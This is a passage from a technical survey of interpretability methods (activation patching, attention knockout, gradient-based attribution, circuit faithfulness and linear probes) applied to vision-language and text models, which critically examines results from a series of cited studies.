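In a text prompt, a researcher can replace one word with another that has the same number of tokens and leave the rest unchanged. Replacing an object in an image, such as a cup, is harder because the cup spans several image tokens, there is no vocabulary of substitutes, and the encoder spreads information about the cup to other tokens. Covering the cup with a grey rectangle removes it before encoding, but the rectangle may itself affect the model's activations. Deleting the image tokens at the cup's location leaves the other tokens unchanged, but those may still contain information about the cup.

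Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) published the first tracing study of a vision-language model, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied BLIP, a 2022 model in which a question encoder gets image information through cross-attention (text positions attend to the encoded image) and a separate decoder writes the answer. They multiplied all 577 image embeddings by noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, then restored one hidden state at a time. They used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly, compared with 26% for location and 3% for counting, where it tended to write digits but the reference answers were words.

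On average across 200 questions, restoring activations had much effect only in the final layer of the question encoder and the last three of the decoder's twelve layers. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers may override what earlier layers contribute. The second explanation is plausible because each later cross-attention step reintroduces the corrupted image, so a state restored early may not stay uncorrupted for long.

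The experimenter must also choose the strength of the noise. Average recovery fell as the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 30, and was negative for a few values. The experiments used 5 as a compromise between noise so weak that patching is trivial and noise so strong that restoration is impossible.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs from the first in one respect. For example, their method, NOTICE, pairs a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, and the model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat". Other pairs differ in the state of an object, such as a modern or an ancient building, or in the emotion on a face. They applied NOTICE to BLIP and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same general design as Gemma-3-4B.

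The choice of corruption changed which layers appeared to matter. With noise, only the last MLP layers had a noticeable effect in either model, much as in the 2023 study. With matched photographs, early and middle MLP layers mattered. When the researchers made the second image by repainting part of the first with an image generator, BLIP's pattern of effects closely resembled the one from matched photographs. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have left the middle layers out of the graph.

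This doesn't prove that the graph from matched pairs is right. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer it partly because it resembles what they found by corrupting the text, and because earlier studies of language models also emphasised the middle layers. They also cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise on text embeddings can produce illusory results. These points favour matched pairs, but nobody has independently identified a mechanism in BLIP against which to check either graph.

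The two corruptions also test different things. Noise damages everything in the picture, so restoring any part of the processing might help. A puppy–goat pair leaves the grass, the pose and the presence of an animal unchanged, so the components that handle those won't show an effect. In practice the match is imperfect because backgrounds vary between real photographs and the image generator sometimes adds artefacts such as extra fingers.

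The measured effect also depends on which token position is patched. In LLaVA, restoring single attention heads changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average at the correct answer word, but by as much as 0.4 for some heads at the marker that opens the model's turn. Golovanevsky and colleagues used only questions that BLIP answered correctly, which were 16% of those on the subject–verb–object photographs, so on that task their graph describes only the minority of cases that BLIP gets right.

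Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, corrupted the question instead of the image. They had tried adding noise on LLaVA-7B, but the noise had to cover 576 image tokens as well as some words, and restoring activations recovered little after that much corruption. For a photograph of the Space Needle and a question about which city "this building" is in, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The model then no longer needs the photograph, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. They then restored the outputs of MLP or attention blocks, in one layer or a window of adjacent layers.

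In LLaVA, MLPs in layers 1–4 had the largest effects, and restoring a single layer was enough to see a clear effect. In the text-only version of the same language model, the largest effects were in layers 4–7, and Basu and colleagues had to restore five layers at once to see a clear effect. They concluded that multimodal models retrieve stored facts from earlier layers than text-only models do.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The corruption changed words in the question, and restoring activations in early layers may do little more than undo that change, so that later layers again process a question about "this building". The supporting evidence is that editing one early MLP could correct wrong answers. On about 450 questions, this raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82 and lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 1.5%. Editing early layers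 also worked better than editing later ones. Early MLPs are therefore a good place to change an answer, but this doesn't show that the model stored the fact there.

Replacing activations is more complicated in newer architectures that feed visual features into the language model at several points. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) corrupted videos by shuffling their frames, then restored activations from the original order. In Qwen3-VL, the vision encoder's features enter the language model at the start and again inside each of its first three layers. Restoring the image tokens only at the input of the first layer therefore underestimates their effect, because the shuffled features enter again inside those layers.

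### The order in which image information reaches the answer

Zhang and colleagues used attention knockout to find out in which layers information moves from the image to the question and from there to the answer. They took about 5,500 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The six types of question they used include choosing between two attributes ("wood or metal?"), comparing objects, and locating an object in the picture. They kept only the questions each model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked one route in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer word. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

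Blocking the question positions from the image had the largest effect. Around layers 0–4, it lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% on average. Around layer 10, it lowered the probability again, by about 21% on average for four of the six question types and by less for the two that require comparison or logic. Blocking the last position from the question had its effect in the middle layers, where the drop reached about 30% for questions about attributes. Blocking the last position from the image made almost no difference, except slightly for the open-ended questions. The arrows in the causal graph therefore run from image to question to answer, with at most a weak arrow directly from image to answer.

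Zhang and colleagues then divided the image tokens by whether they overlapped an object that the question mentioned. Tokens outside those objects accounted for most of the first drop, and tokens on the objects accounted for most of the second. They interpret this to mean that the model first transfers general information about the image to the question positions and then adds detail about the relevant objects. Three other models in the LLaVA family gave similar results, though in the 7B version the tokens outside the objects mattered less at the first stage.

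The evidence for the first stage is weaker than it looks. If the windows are centred, every window around layers 0–4 includes layer 0 and no later window does, so the drop would look the same if layer 0 alone were responsible. The researchers report similar trends with other window sizes, but if only layer 0 matters, the drop should narrow as the window does, which would be easy to check. The drop could also be large because image tokens make up most of the sequence, and a question token that suddenly cannot attend to any of them may end up in a state that later layers handle badly, whatever information it has lost. Tokens outside the objects are usually the majority, so blocking them would do the most damage of this kind. The second drop is harder to explain in either of these ways, since it comes mainly from blocking the few tokens on the objects.

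### Tokens, components and layers together

Knockout shows which groups of positions exchange information but not which components process it. Li and colleagues used patching to cover more of the model, in a framework called Fine-grained Cross-modal Causal Tracing. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether the picture contained a certain object, always one that was present. They corrupted the input by adding Gaussian noise to the whole image.

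They sorted the tokens into seven groups: image tokens before, on and after the object, text tokens near the start of the question, the word for the object, later text tokens, and the last token. For each group, they restored the attention output, the MLP output or the hidden state, one layer at a time across 32 layers.

Restoring the attention output at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. Around layer 15, attention from that token to the object's image tokens and to the word for the object also rose sharply. The effects for MLPs appeared at the object's image tokens in early layers, at the word for the object in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. Hidden states mattered at the image positions in layers 0–10 and at the last token in layers 18–31.

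This broadly matches the order that Zhang and colleagues found with a different intervention, which is reassuring, although the method itself guarantees part of the late effect at the last token. The result is harder to reconcile with NOTICE, in which noise hid the effect of the middle layers in the same LLaVA model. One difference is that Li and colleagues restored whole groups of tokens. The strength of the noise may also differ, but they do not state it.

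They also tested whether the findings could be used to improve the model's accuracy. While the model runs, their method takes the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the three layers with the highest recovery rates, weights them by those rates, and adds them to the outputs of later layers. On adversarially chosen questions about whether an object is present, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 78.96% to 85.17%. Restricting the method to the first ten layers gave 78.46%, and restricting it to the last ten gave 80.42%, so the middle layers are the better place to intervene. Without the weighting, accuracy was still 84.42%, so the recovery rates' use as weights contributed less than one point of the roughly six-point gain.

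### Video

In a video, the model also has to relate frames to one another. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) used attention knockout to find which part of the text receives information from the video. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B each received 16 frames, an instruction to choose the correct description, and two descriptions in Italian that differ in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. The 4,800 pairs covered 100 videos, with a third each about space, time and causes. The researchers scored each description by placing it in the response position and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

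In one experiment, researchers blocked attention from one region of the text to the video in all layers at once, and counted how often the preferred description changed.

| Text blocked from the video | Qwen: space | Qwen: time | Qwen: causes | LLaVA: space | LLaVA: time | LLaVA: causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.2% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Description A | 17.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
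| Description B | 15.0% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| Instruction and both descriptions | 26.4% | 18.8% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 20.1% |
| Response | 8.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The video thus affects the choice mainly through the two descriptions, and hardly at all through the instruction or directly through the response. The accuracy results support this. On questions about causes, Qwen scored 81% with the video and 62% with text alone, a difference of 19 points. Blocking the instruction and both descriptions from attending to the video removed 15.5 of those points, even though the response could still attend to every frame. On questions about space and causes, this route accounts for roughly 80–90% of the video's benefit in both models.

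Within the descriptions, blocking the nouns generally hurt performance the most. Verbs mattered more in the questions about time than in the other questions. Repeating the experiment with 600 pairs translated into English gave broadly similar results, although those for time differed somewhat.

The results for time are difficult to use in any case. Both models scored below chance, at 43% and 44%, but reached 77% and 73% when they only had to name the letter of the correct description. Much of the problem is the wording. On pairs where the correct description used "while", the models were right 13% and 17% of the time, even with the video. A knockout on these pairs therefore traces how information reaches a score that is a poor measure of what the model can see.

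Testa and colleagues place the strongest effects in middle to late layers, later than Zhang and colleagues do, but the two studies measure different things. Testa and colleagues blocked all layers at once, then applied the model's output step to the hidden states after each layer. An effect at layer 22 therefore means that the difference becomes readable there, and the information may have left the video tokens much earlier.

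Two other studies differ on the importance of attention between video frames. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (Gou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the models rely more on text retrieving information from the video than on attention among video tokens. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that information about time builds up through attention between frames, collects in the last frame and then passes to the question. Both findings could be true if only questions about the order of events require attention between frames. A graph built from a general set of video questions might then omit arrows between frames that are essential for questions about order.

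### The number of runs

Testing $N$ places takes $N + 2$ runs for each prompt: one clean, one corrupted, and one for each patch. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that control robots, identifies the number of runs as the method's main drawback. Reusing stored activations from the layers before the patch saves some work, but the number of runs still grows linearly with the number of places.

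Li and colleagues tested 7 × 3 × 32 = 672 places, which comes to 337,000 runs for 500 photographs and one model. They kept the number that low by sorting the tokens into seven groups. Testing 600 positions one by one would mean 57,600 places and about 29 million runs. But when a group such as "the image tokens on the object" has a large effect, we can't tell whether two of its tokens matter or all of them.

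Knockout takes less computation because there are few routes to block. Zhang and colleagues tested six routes in each of 40 layers, which takes 241 runs per question, including one with nothing blocked, or about 1.3 million runs in total. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that each patching experiment took 10 to 12 hours for BLIP on one consumer graphics card, and 90 to 96 hours for LLaVA.

Path patching takes the most compute because it needs a run for every arrow, and even the coarse graph of Gemma-3-4B had about 80 million arrows. Researchers therefore use it on a few arrows they already suspect are important, or use gradients to estimate the effects of all the arrows at once.

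### What patching leaves out

Causal tracing identifies individual components but does not by itself extract the subgraph that connects them, as Lin and colleagues point out. For example, Li and colleagues found effects at the object's image tokens in early layers and at the last token in middle layers. Path patching or a similar test would be needed to show that the graph has an edge from the first to the second.

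Patching also doesn't reveal what information an activation carries. If restoring the attention output at the last token in layer 15 brings back the answer "yes", that vector might represent a cup, the presence of the object in the question, a tendency to say "yes", or the sharpness of the picture. All of these differ between a clean photograph and a noisy one. An experimenter could separate some of them by copying the vector into a run that asks about a dog in a photograph without a dog. If the answer becomes "yes", the vector wasn't specifically about cups. Li and colleagues traced only questions whose correct answer was "yes", so their recovery rates don't show whether a vector is specific to one object.

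The last problem is that patching mixes activations from two runs, and the model might never produce that mixture itself. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be activations at two image tokens that both equal 1 when there is a cup and 0 when there isn't, and let a later neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$. On every photograph the two activations are equal and the neuron outputs 0. Restoring $z_1$ alone in a corrupted run makes $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the neuron outputs 1. The graph then gains an arrow from $z_1$ to a neuron that is never active in normal use. Patching both activations together would avoid this, but the researcher would need to know already that they belong together. Using matched photographs does not solve the problem either. The puppy and the goat are both natural images, but a hidden state that is part puppy and part goat may not arise from any image.

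## Estimating effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every effect it measures. Gradients give the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes, so they can estimate all those effects at once. This is much faster, but the estimates can be inaccurate because a gradient describes very small changes and patching usually makes large ones.

### A straight-line estimate

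Let $m(a)$ be the output measure, such as the logit of "yes" minus that of "no", as a function of one activation $a$, with everything else as in the clean run. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$ and measures $m(a') - m(a)$. A Taylor series expresses the same difference as

$$m(a') - m(a) = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

where $\nabla m(a)$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, keeps only the first term:

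$$\text{effect} \approx (a'-a)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

If an activation is 2 on the photograph with a cup and 0.5 on the one without, and the gradient is 3, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 3 = −4.5.

Running the model once on each photograph gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives $\nabla m$ for every component. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, regardless of the number of components.

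Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to arrows and called the result edge attribution patching. For an arrow from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the vector that $v$ takes as input. As in path patching, only the term from $u$ changes, so the input of $v$ changes by exactly $a'_u - a_u$. The gradient at that input covers only the influence that passes through $v$, so other routes from $u$ to the output do not enter the score. The same single backward pass produces all of these gradients. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values as the circuit.

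*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports roughly a million edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and uses 600 prompts to find each circuit. At the 100 runs per second assumed earlier, ablating every edge on every prompt would take 69 days, while the gradient estimate would take less than a minute.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

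If both inputs to the AND-like neuron from the discussion of redundancy, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, are 1 on the photograph with a cup and 0 on the one without, $y$ falls from 1 to 0. At (1, 1) the gradient with respect to each input is 1, and each input changes by −1, so the two estimates add up to −2. The true change is only −1, because $y$ reaches 0 halfway between the two sets of inputs and stays there, while the linear estimate keeps falling.

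Attention can produce the opposite error. Suppose a head attends to two positions and gives one of them a weight of 0.99. The slope of the softmax there is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a patch lowers that position's score by 6, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.06, but it actually falls by 0.79. Gradients can therefore make a head that attends almost entirely to the cup appear insensitive to patches.

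The method fails completely with some output measures. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is never negative and is zero in the unpatched run, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific measures such as logit differences.

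They also checked their estimates against real patching in a small text-only model that completes Python docstrings. Agreement was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates tended to be about twice the measured effects. For the outliers they examined, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as they moved the activation towards its corrupted value, much as in the ReLU example.

The method still recovered circuits surprisingly well. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time, on three text tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching matched the known circuit best on two of the three. The sizes of the estimates can be quite wrong without spoiling the result, because choosing the top edges requires only a rough ranking. Syed and colleagues point out that the handmade circuits are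 also imperfect. They recommended using gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than gradients alone.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deal with the switching-off problem by computing the gradient at several points between the two inputs and averaging. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with edge attribution patching. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, give the version for a single component $u$:

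$$E(u) = \left|(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{i}{k}(e - e')}\right|$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the input vectors for the two prompts, and $k$ is the number of steps, usually 5. All the components share the same path, so the method needs $k$ backward passes in total rather than $k$ per component.

The gradient of the AND-like neuron is 1 for the first half of the path from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, so each input gets a score of −½ (before taking the absolute value), and the two scores add up to the correct −1. With only five steps, the average is 0.6 because three of the five points lie where the neuron is on.

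This corrects the estimate of the total effect but not the estimates for individual edges. Removing $x_1$ alone lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The plain gradient estimated this change correctly, but the corrected method gives half of it. The OR-like neuron from earlier, $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, is a useful comparison.

| Change in $y$ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs removed | −1 | −1 |
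| One input removed | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate for one input | −1 | 0 |
| Averaged-gradient estimate for one input | −½ | −½ |

Averaging gives both causes in the OR a nonzero score, which helps find redundant image tokens. But the scores are identical in the two columns, so they can't be used to tell whether the model needs both tokens or either one is enough. Each score is a share of a joint effect, not the effect of intervening on that token alone.

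Inside a network, even the total can be wrong, because activations don't change linearly when the input does. If $a = e^2$ and $m = a^2$, moving $e$ from 0 to 1 changes $m$ by 1, but the formula gives ⅔.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, added the second-order term of the Taylor series and tested this correction in text-only models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Correcting with the network's curvature, in five steps along the path, reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

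They also define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. They propose computing the score for every component and correcting only those with high scores. But computing the score already requires the second-order term, so the simple correction needs no further computation. Selecting components therefore saves work only when the correction takes several steps.

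The correction has two limits that matter for causal graphs. First, it assumes smooth functions. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, so a single-step correction would leave the estimate of −2 unchanged. Second, it treats components one at a time. For the smooth function $y = x_1x_2$, each single-input estimate of −1 is exact, but removing both inputs changes $y$ by −1, while the estimates sum to −2. The difference comes from an interaction between the two inputs, and computing this interaction for every pair would take a number of passes that grows with the square of the number of components.

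Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more, which seems to conflict with the few passes needed above. They probably followed a separate path for each component's activation, which estimates each effect more accurately but prevents the components from sharing computation.

### The faithfulness score

Since neither estimate is reliable edge by edge, researchers usually test the finished circuit as a whole. They ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

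$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the output measure for the full model, $m(C)$ the measure with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measure with every component ablated. If the three values are 4, 3 and −1, the faithfulness score is 4/5 = 0.8.

The score depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Suppose component $A$ adds 4 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −4 on a prompt with the opposite answer, while component $B$ adds 3 on both. The circuit contains only $A$. If the ablation inserts activations from the opposite prompt, $B$ still contributes 3, so $m(M) = 7$, $m(C) = 7$ and $m(\varnothing) = -1$, and the score is 1. If it sets components to zero, $m(M) = 7$, $m(C) = 4$ and $m(\varnothing) = 0$, and the score is 0.57. Inserting activations tests whether the circuit accounts for the difference between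 the two prompts. Zeroing tests whether the circuit produces the output on its own. If the two inputs are photographs that differ only in whether the cup is present, inserting activations from the one without it preserves everything the model computes about the table.

The score can also exceed 1, if the circuit does better than the full model, or be negative, if the circuit does worse than ablating everything. Of the 817 scores that Rai and colleagues report for circuits tested on variants of a task, 125 fall outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. The highest comes from a case where the full model hardly outperformed the fully ablated one, so the denominator was close to zero.

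Still, the faithfulness score can reveal failures that a comparison with a known circuit misses. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching to contain at least 90% of the nodes in the handmade circuit for working out who received a drink had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for a number-comparison task reached 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still fail if a few connections are missing, so the agreement with handmade circuits that Syed and colleagues reported is less reassuring.

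In Rai and colleagues' results for sentences with two names, circuits with 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness of 0.07 when found with plain gradients, 0.73 with integrated gradients, and 0.94 with direct ablation of each edge. The comparison is rough because at least some of the direct-ablation runs used fewer prompts. Plain gradients were weaker on other tasks too. Across the tasks and models the team tested, 17 of 59 plain-gradient circuits scored below 0.3 on the kind of prompt used to find them, while all 69 integrated-gradient circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. All of these models were text-only.

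### Edge circuits in vision transformers

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same methods work on images. It uses ViT-B, a transformer that classifies photographs, and OpenCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. Neither generates text, but multimodal models often use a network of this kind as their image encoder.

The Vi-CD experiments used 128 photographs for each class of object, all of which the model classified correctly. Software cut the object out of each photograph and filled the hole with plausible background to make a matched corrupted image. Vi-CD then goes through the edges one by one, replaces each edge's activation with the one from the corrupted image, and permanently removes the edge if the score for the correct class hardly changes. To keep the number of edges manageable, all the heads in an attention block share one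 input node.

Vi-CD kept nearly all of ViT-B's accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. Circuits from integrated gradients needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and circuits from plain gradients were little better than random ones. Raising the number of integration steps from 3 to 10 barely helped, so a coarse approximation of the integral was not the main problem.

The comparison does not by itself show that gradients are worse on images, because Vi-CD differs from the gradient methods in two ways. It measures each effect directly, and it re-measures after every removal, so it can detect when a formerly redundant edge has become essential. The gradient methods score every edge once, in the intact model. Recomputing the gradients after each batch of removals would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

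The faithfulness test is also lenient. Żukowska and colleagues measure a class circuit's accuracy on images of that class, so a circuit that always predicted "zebra" would score perfectly on zebras. Some of their other results reduce this concern. Circuits for two corgi breeds share more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, and combining the circuits for two classes gives a working classifier that distinguishes those classes.

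The best evidence comes from an intervention on CLIP. Writing a misleading word on a photograph can make the model classify the photograph by the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 such words and removed the direction associated with the attack at the circuits' components. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. When the text was in a frame around the picture, the defence lowered clean accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

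Because Vi-CD patches every edge at least once, using it on a large language model would require the computation that gradients were meant to avoid.

### The same task as an image and as text

Nikankin and colleagues applied integrated gradients to three full multimodal models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote five tasks, each with an image form and a text form. For example, a model might count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about a person or landmark, and the mood of a scene. The nodes were attention heads and single MLP neurons at particular positions. For each task and form, they took the smallest set of nodes with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, this set contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

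The overlap between the two circuits for a task averaged only 18%, on a scale where 0% is the overlap of random circuits and 100% means the circuits are identical. Overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the image or the list. It was 12% at the question, even though the wording was the same, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

100% is too high a standard for these percentages. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one text task in half and found a circuit from each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). Their circuits consist of edges in other models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, 38% may be a large part of the achievable overlap, while 12% looks like a real difference.

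Different components can also perform the same function, which Nikankin and colleagues tested by swapping parts between the image and text circuits. Faithfulness stayed high, compared with inserting random components, when they swapped the parts that process the question or the parts that produce the answer. It fell to the random level when they swapped the parts that process the image or the list. A single graph could therefore describe both forms of the task if it had one node for "reads the question", but not if its nodes were particular heads and neurons. In either case, image processing needs its own graph.

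They then used this finding to improve the models. The hidden states of image tokens come to resemble those of the corresponding words only in later layers, after much of the information has moved to other positions. Copying these late hidden states back into earlier layers raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, about a third of the gap between images and text. This gain is for the best pair of layers among many they tried, so it is probably somewhat overstated. The same procedure usually helped less on text, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

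### Does the circuit survive a change of data?

A faithful circuit may still depend on the particular examples used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against one form of this problem. Their procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if a share of the runs above a threshold $\tau$ includes it. It is certified as outside if a share above $\tau$ excludes it, and otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves it out. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions then stay the same under any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

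$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion. The default settings for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, give $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to a single photograph. Anani and colleagues report radii up to 59, but the formula shows that such a radius requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

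They tested the method on image classifiers and on the text-only GPT-2 small, but not on a multimodal model. In GPT-2 small, certification cut the share of edges needed for full accuracy from 30% to 12.9% on the task about who received the drink, and from 4% to 1% on number comparison. In the image classifier ResNet-101, circuits for single classes shrank from 70% to 34% of the components, and their accuracy rose from 83% to 95%.

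That last improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because a graph that predicts what the model does should reproduce the model's errors. The full model's accuracy was 78%, and 7% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs, while the certified circuits reached 94%. As with the zebras, each circuit was given only photographs of its own class, so these figures partly measure how strongly the circuit is biased towards that class.

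A stable result can also be wrong. If gradients underestimate an edge in the same way on every subset of the data, the procedure will certify that the edge is absent. If either of two edges is enough on its own and the search keeps each in about half the runs, the procedure abstains on both, and the certified circuit omits the cause entirely.

Rai and colleagues made larger changes to the data, again in text-only models. For each pair of tasks, they found circuits for each task alone and for an equal mixture of the two, then measured faithfulness on each task with 5% of the edges. In entity binding, the model recalls which object is in which box, and in sequence completion, it continues a repeated series of names. Each cell in the table gives faithfulness on task A, then on task B.

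| Method and model | Tasks A and B | Circuit from A | Circuit from B | Circuit from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic, entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Plain gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic, entity binding | 0.92, −0.13 | 0.02, 0.49 | 0.71, 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, GPT-2 small | Who received the drink, sequence completion | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |
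| Direct ablation, GPT-2 small | Who received the drink, sequence completion | 0.82, 0.14 | −0.15, 0.56 | 0.84, 0.46 |

Circuits from one task mostly fail on the other. With integrated gradients, the circuit for the mixture of tasks is faithful to both, and nothing indicates that it combines two mechanisms. In the arithmetic example, it shares 15% of its edges with only the arithmetic circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a graph describes one mechanism. With plain gradients, the mixed circuit for the same tasks largely omits entity binding.

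The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or vocabulary of the prompts and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither. Some failures were slight, such as a score of 0.91 where the variant's own circuit scored 0.98, but others were large. On lists of eight objects, a circuit found from questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found from questions about the eighth scored 0.93. A circuit for finding a cup could have the same weakness, since cups also change position between photographs.

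One remedy is to group the prompts by their edge scores before averaging and find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

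## How a linear probe is used to estimate a causal effect

Patching and gradients identify heads and neurons that matter for an answer, but a researcher still has to find out what those components represent. With a linear probe, the researcher first names a concept, such as the presence of a cup, and then looks for a direction in the hidden states that tracks it. A graph built this way has interpretable nodes from the start, but the model may not use those directions.

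### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher runs Gemma-3-4B on a few thousand photographs, half of them with a cup, and stores the hidden state $h$ at the last position after layer 15. With $c = 1$ for photographs with a cup and $c = 0$ for the rest, a logistic probe predicts

$$P(c=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the 2,560 weights in $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The probe's score is $w\cdot h + b$. A concept with several values needs a weight vector for each value and a softmax over the scores, and a numerical property needs a linear regression. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of probe, after subtracting the average hidden state.

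The difference between the two class averages, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, is a simpler concept direction that needs no training. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports that this difference is the most common choice for steering because it works well.

Either kind of direction is specific to one layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared a concept's direction at the start of the band of layers where the concept forms with its direction at the end, for 493 concept-model pairs. The average cosine similarity was only 0.285, so a graph that spans several layers needs a separate probe at each layer.

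### Accuracy, removal and steering

Researchers use a trained probe in three ways that are easy to confuse. The simplest is to treat its accuracy as a measure of how important a concept is to the model's answer. If a probe detects cups with 97% accuracy, the hidden states contain information about cups, but this is only an association. The model may never use that information, or may use it for something other than the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small language models, the internal features behind a probe's score mostly differed from those driving the text the models wrote.

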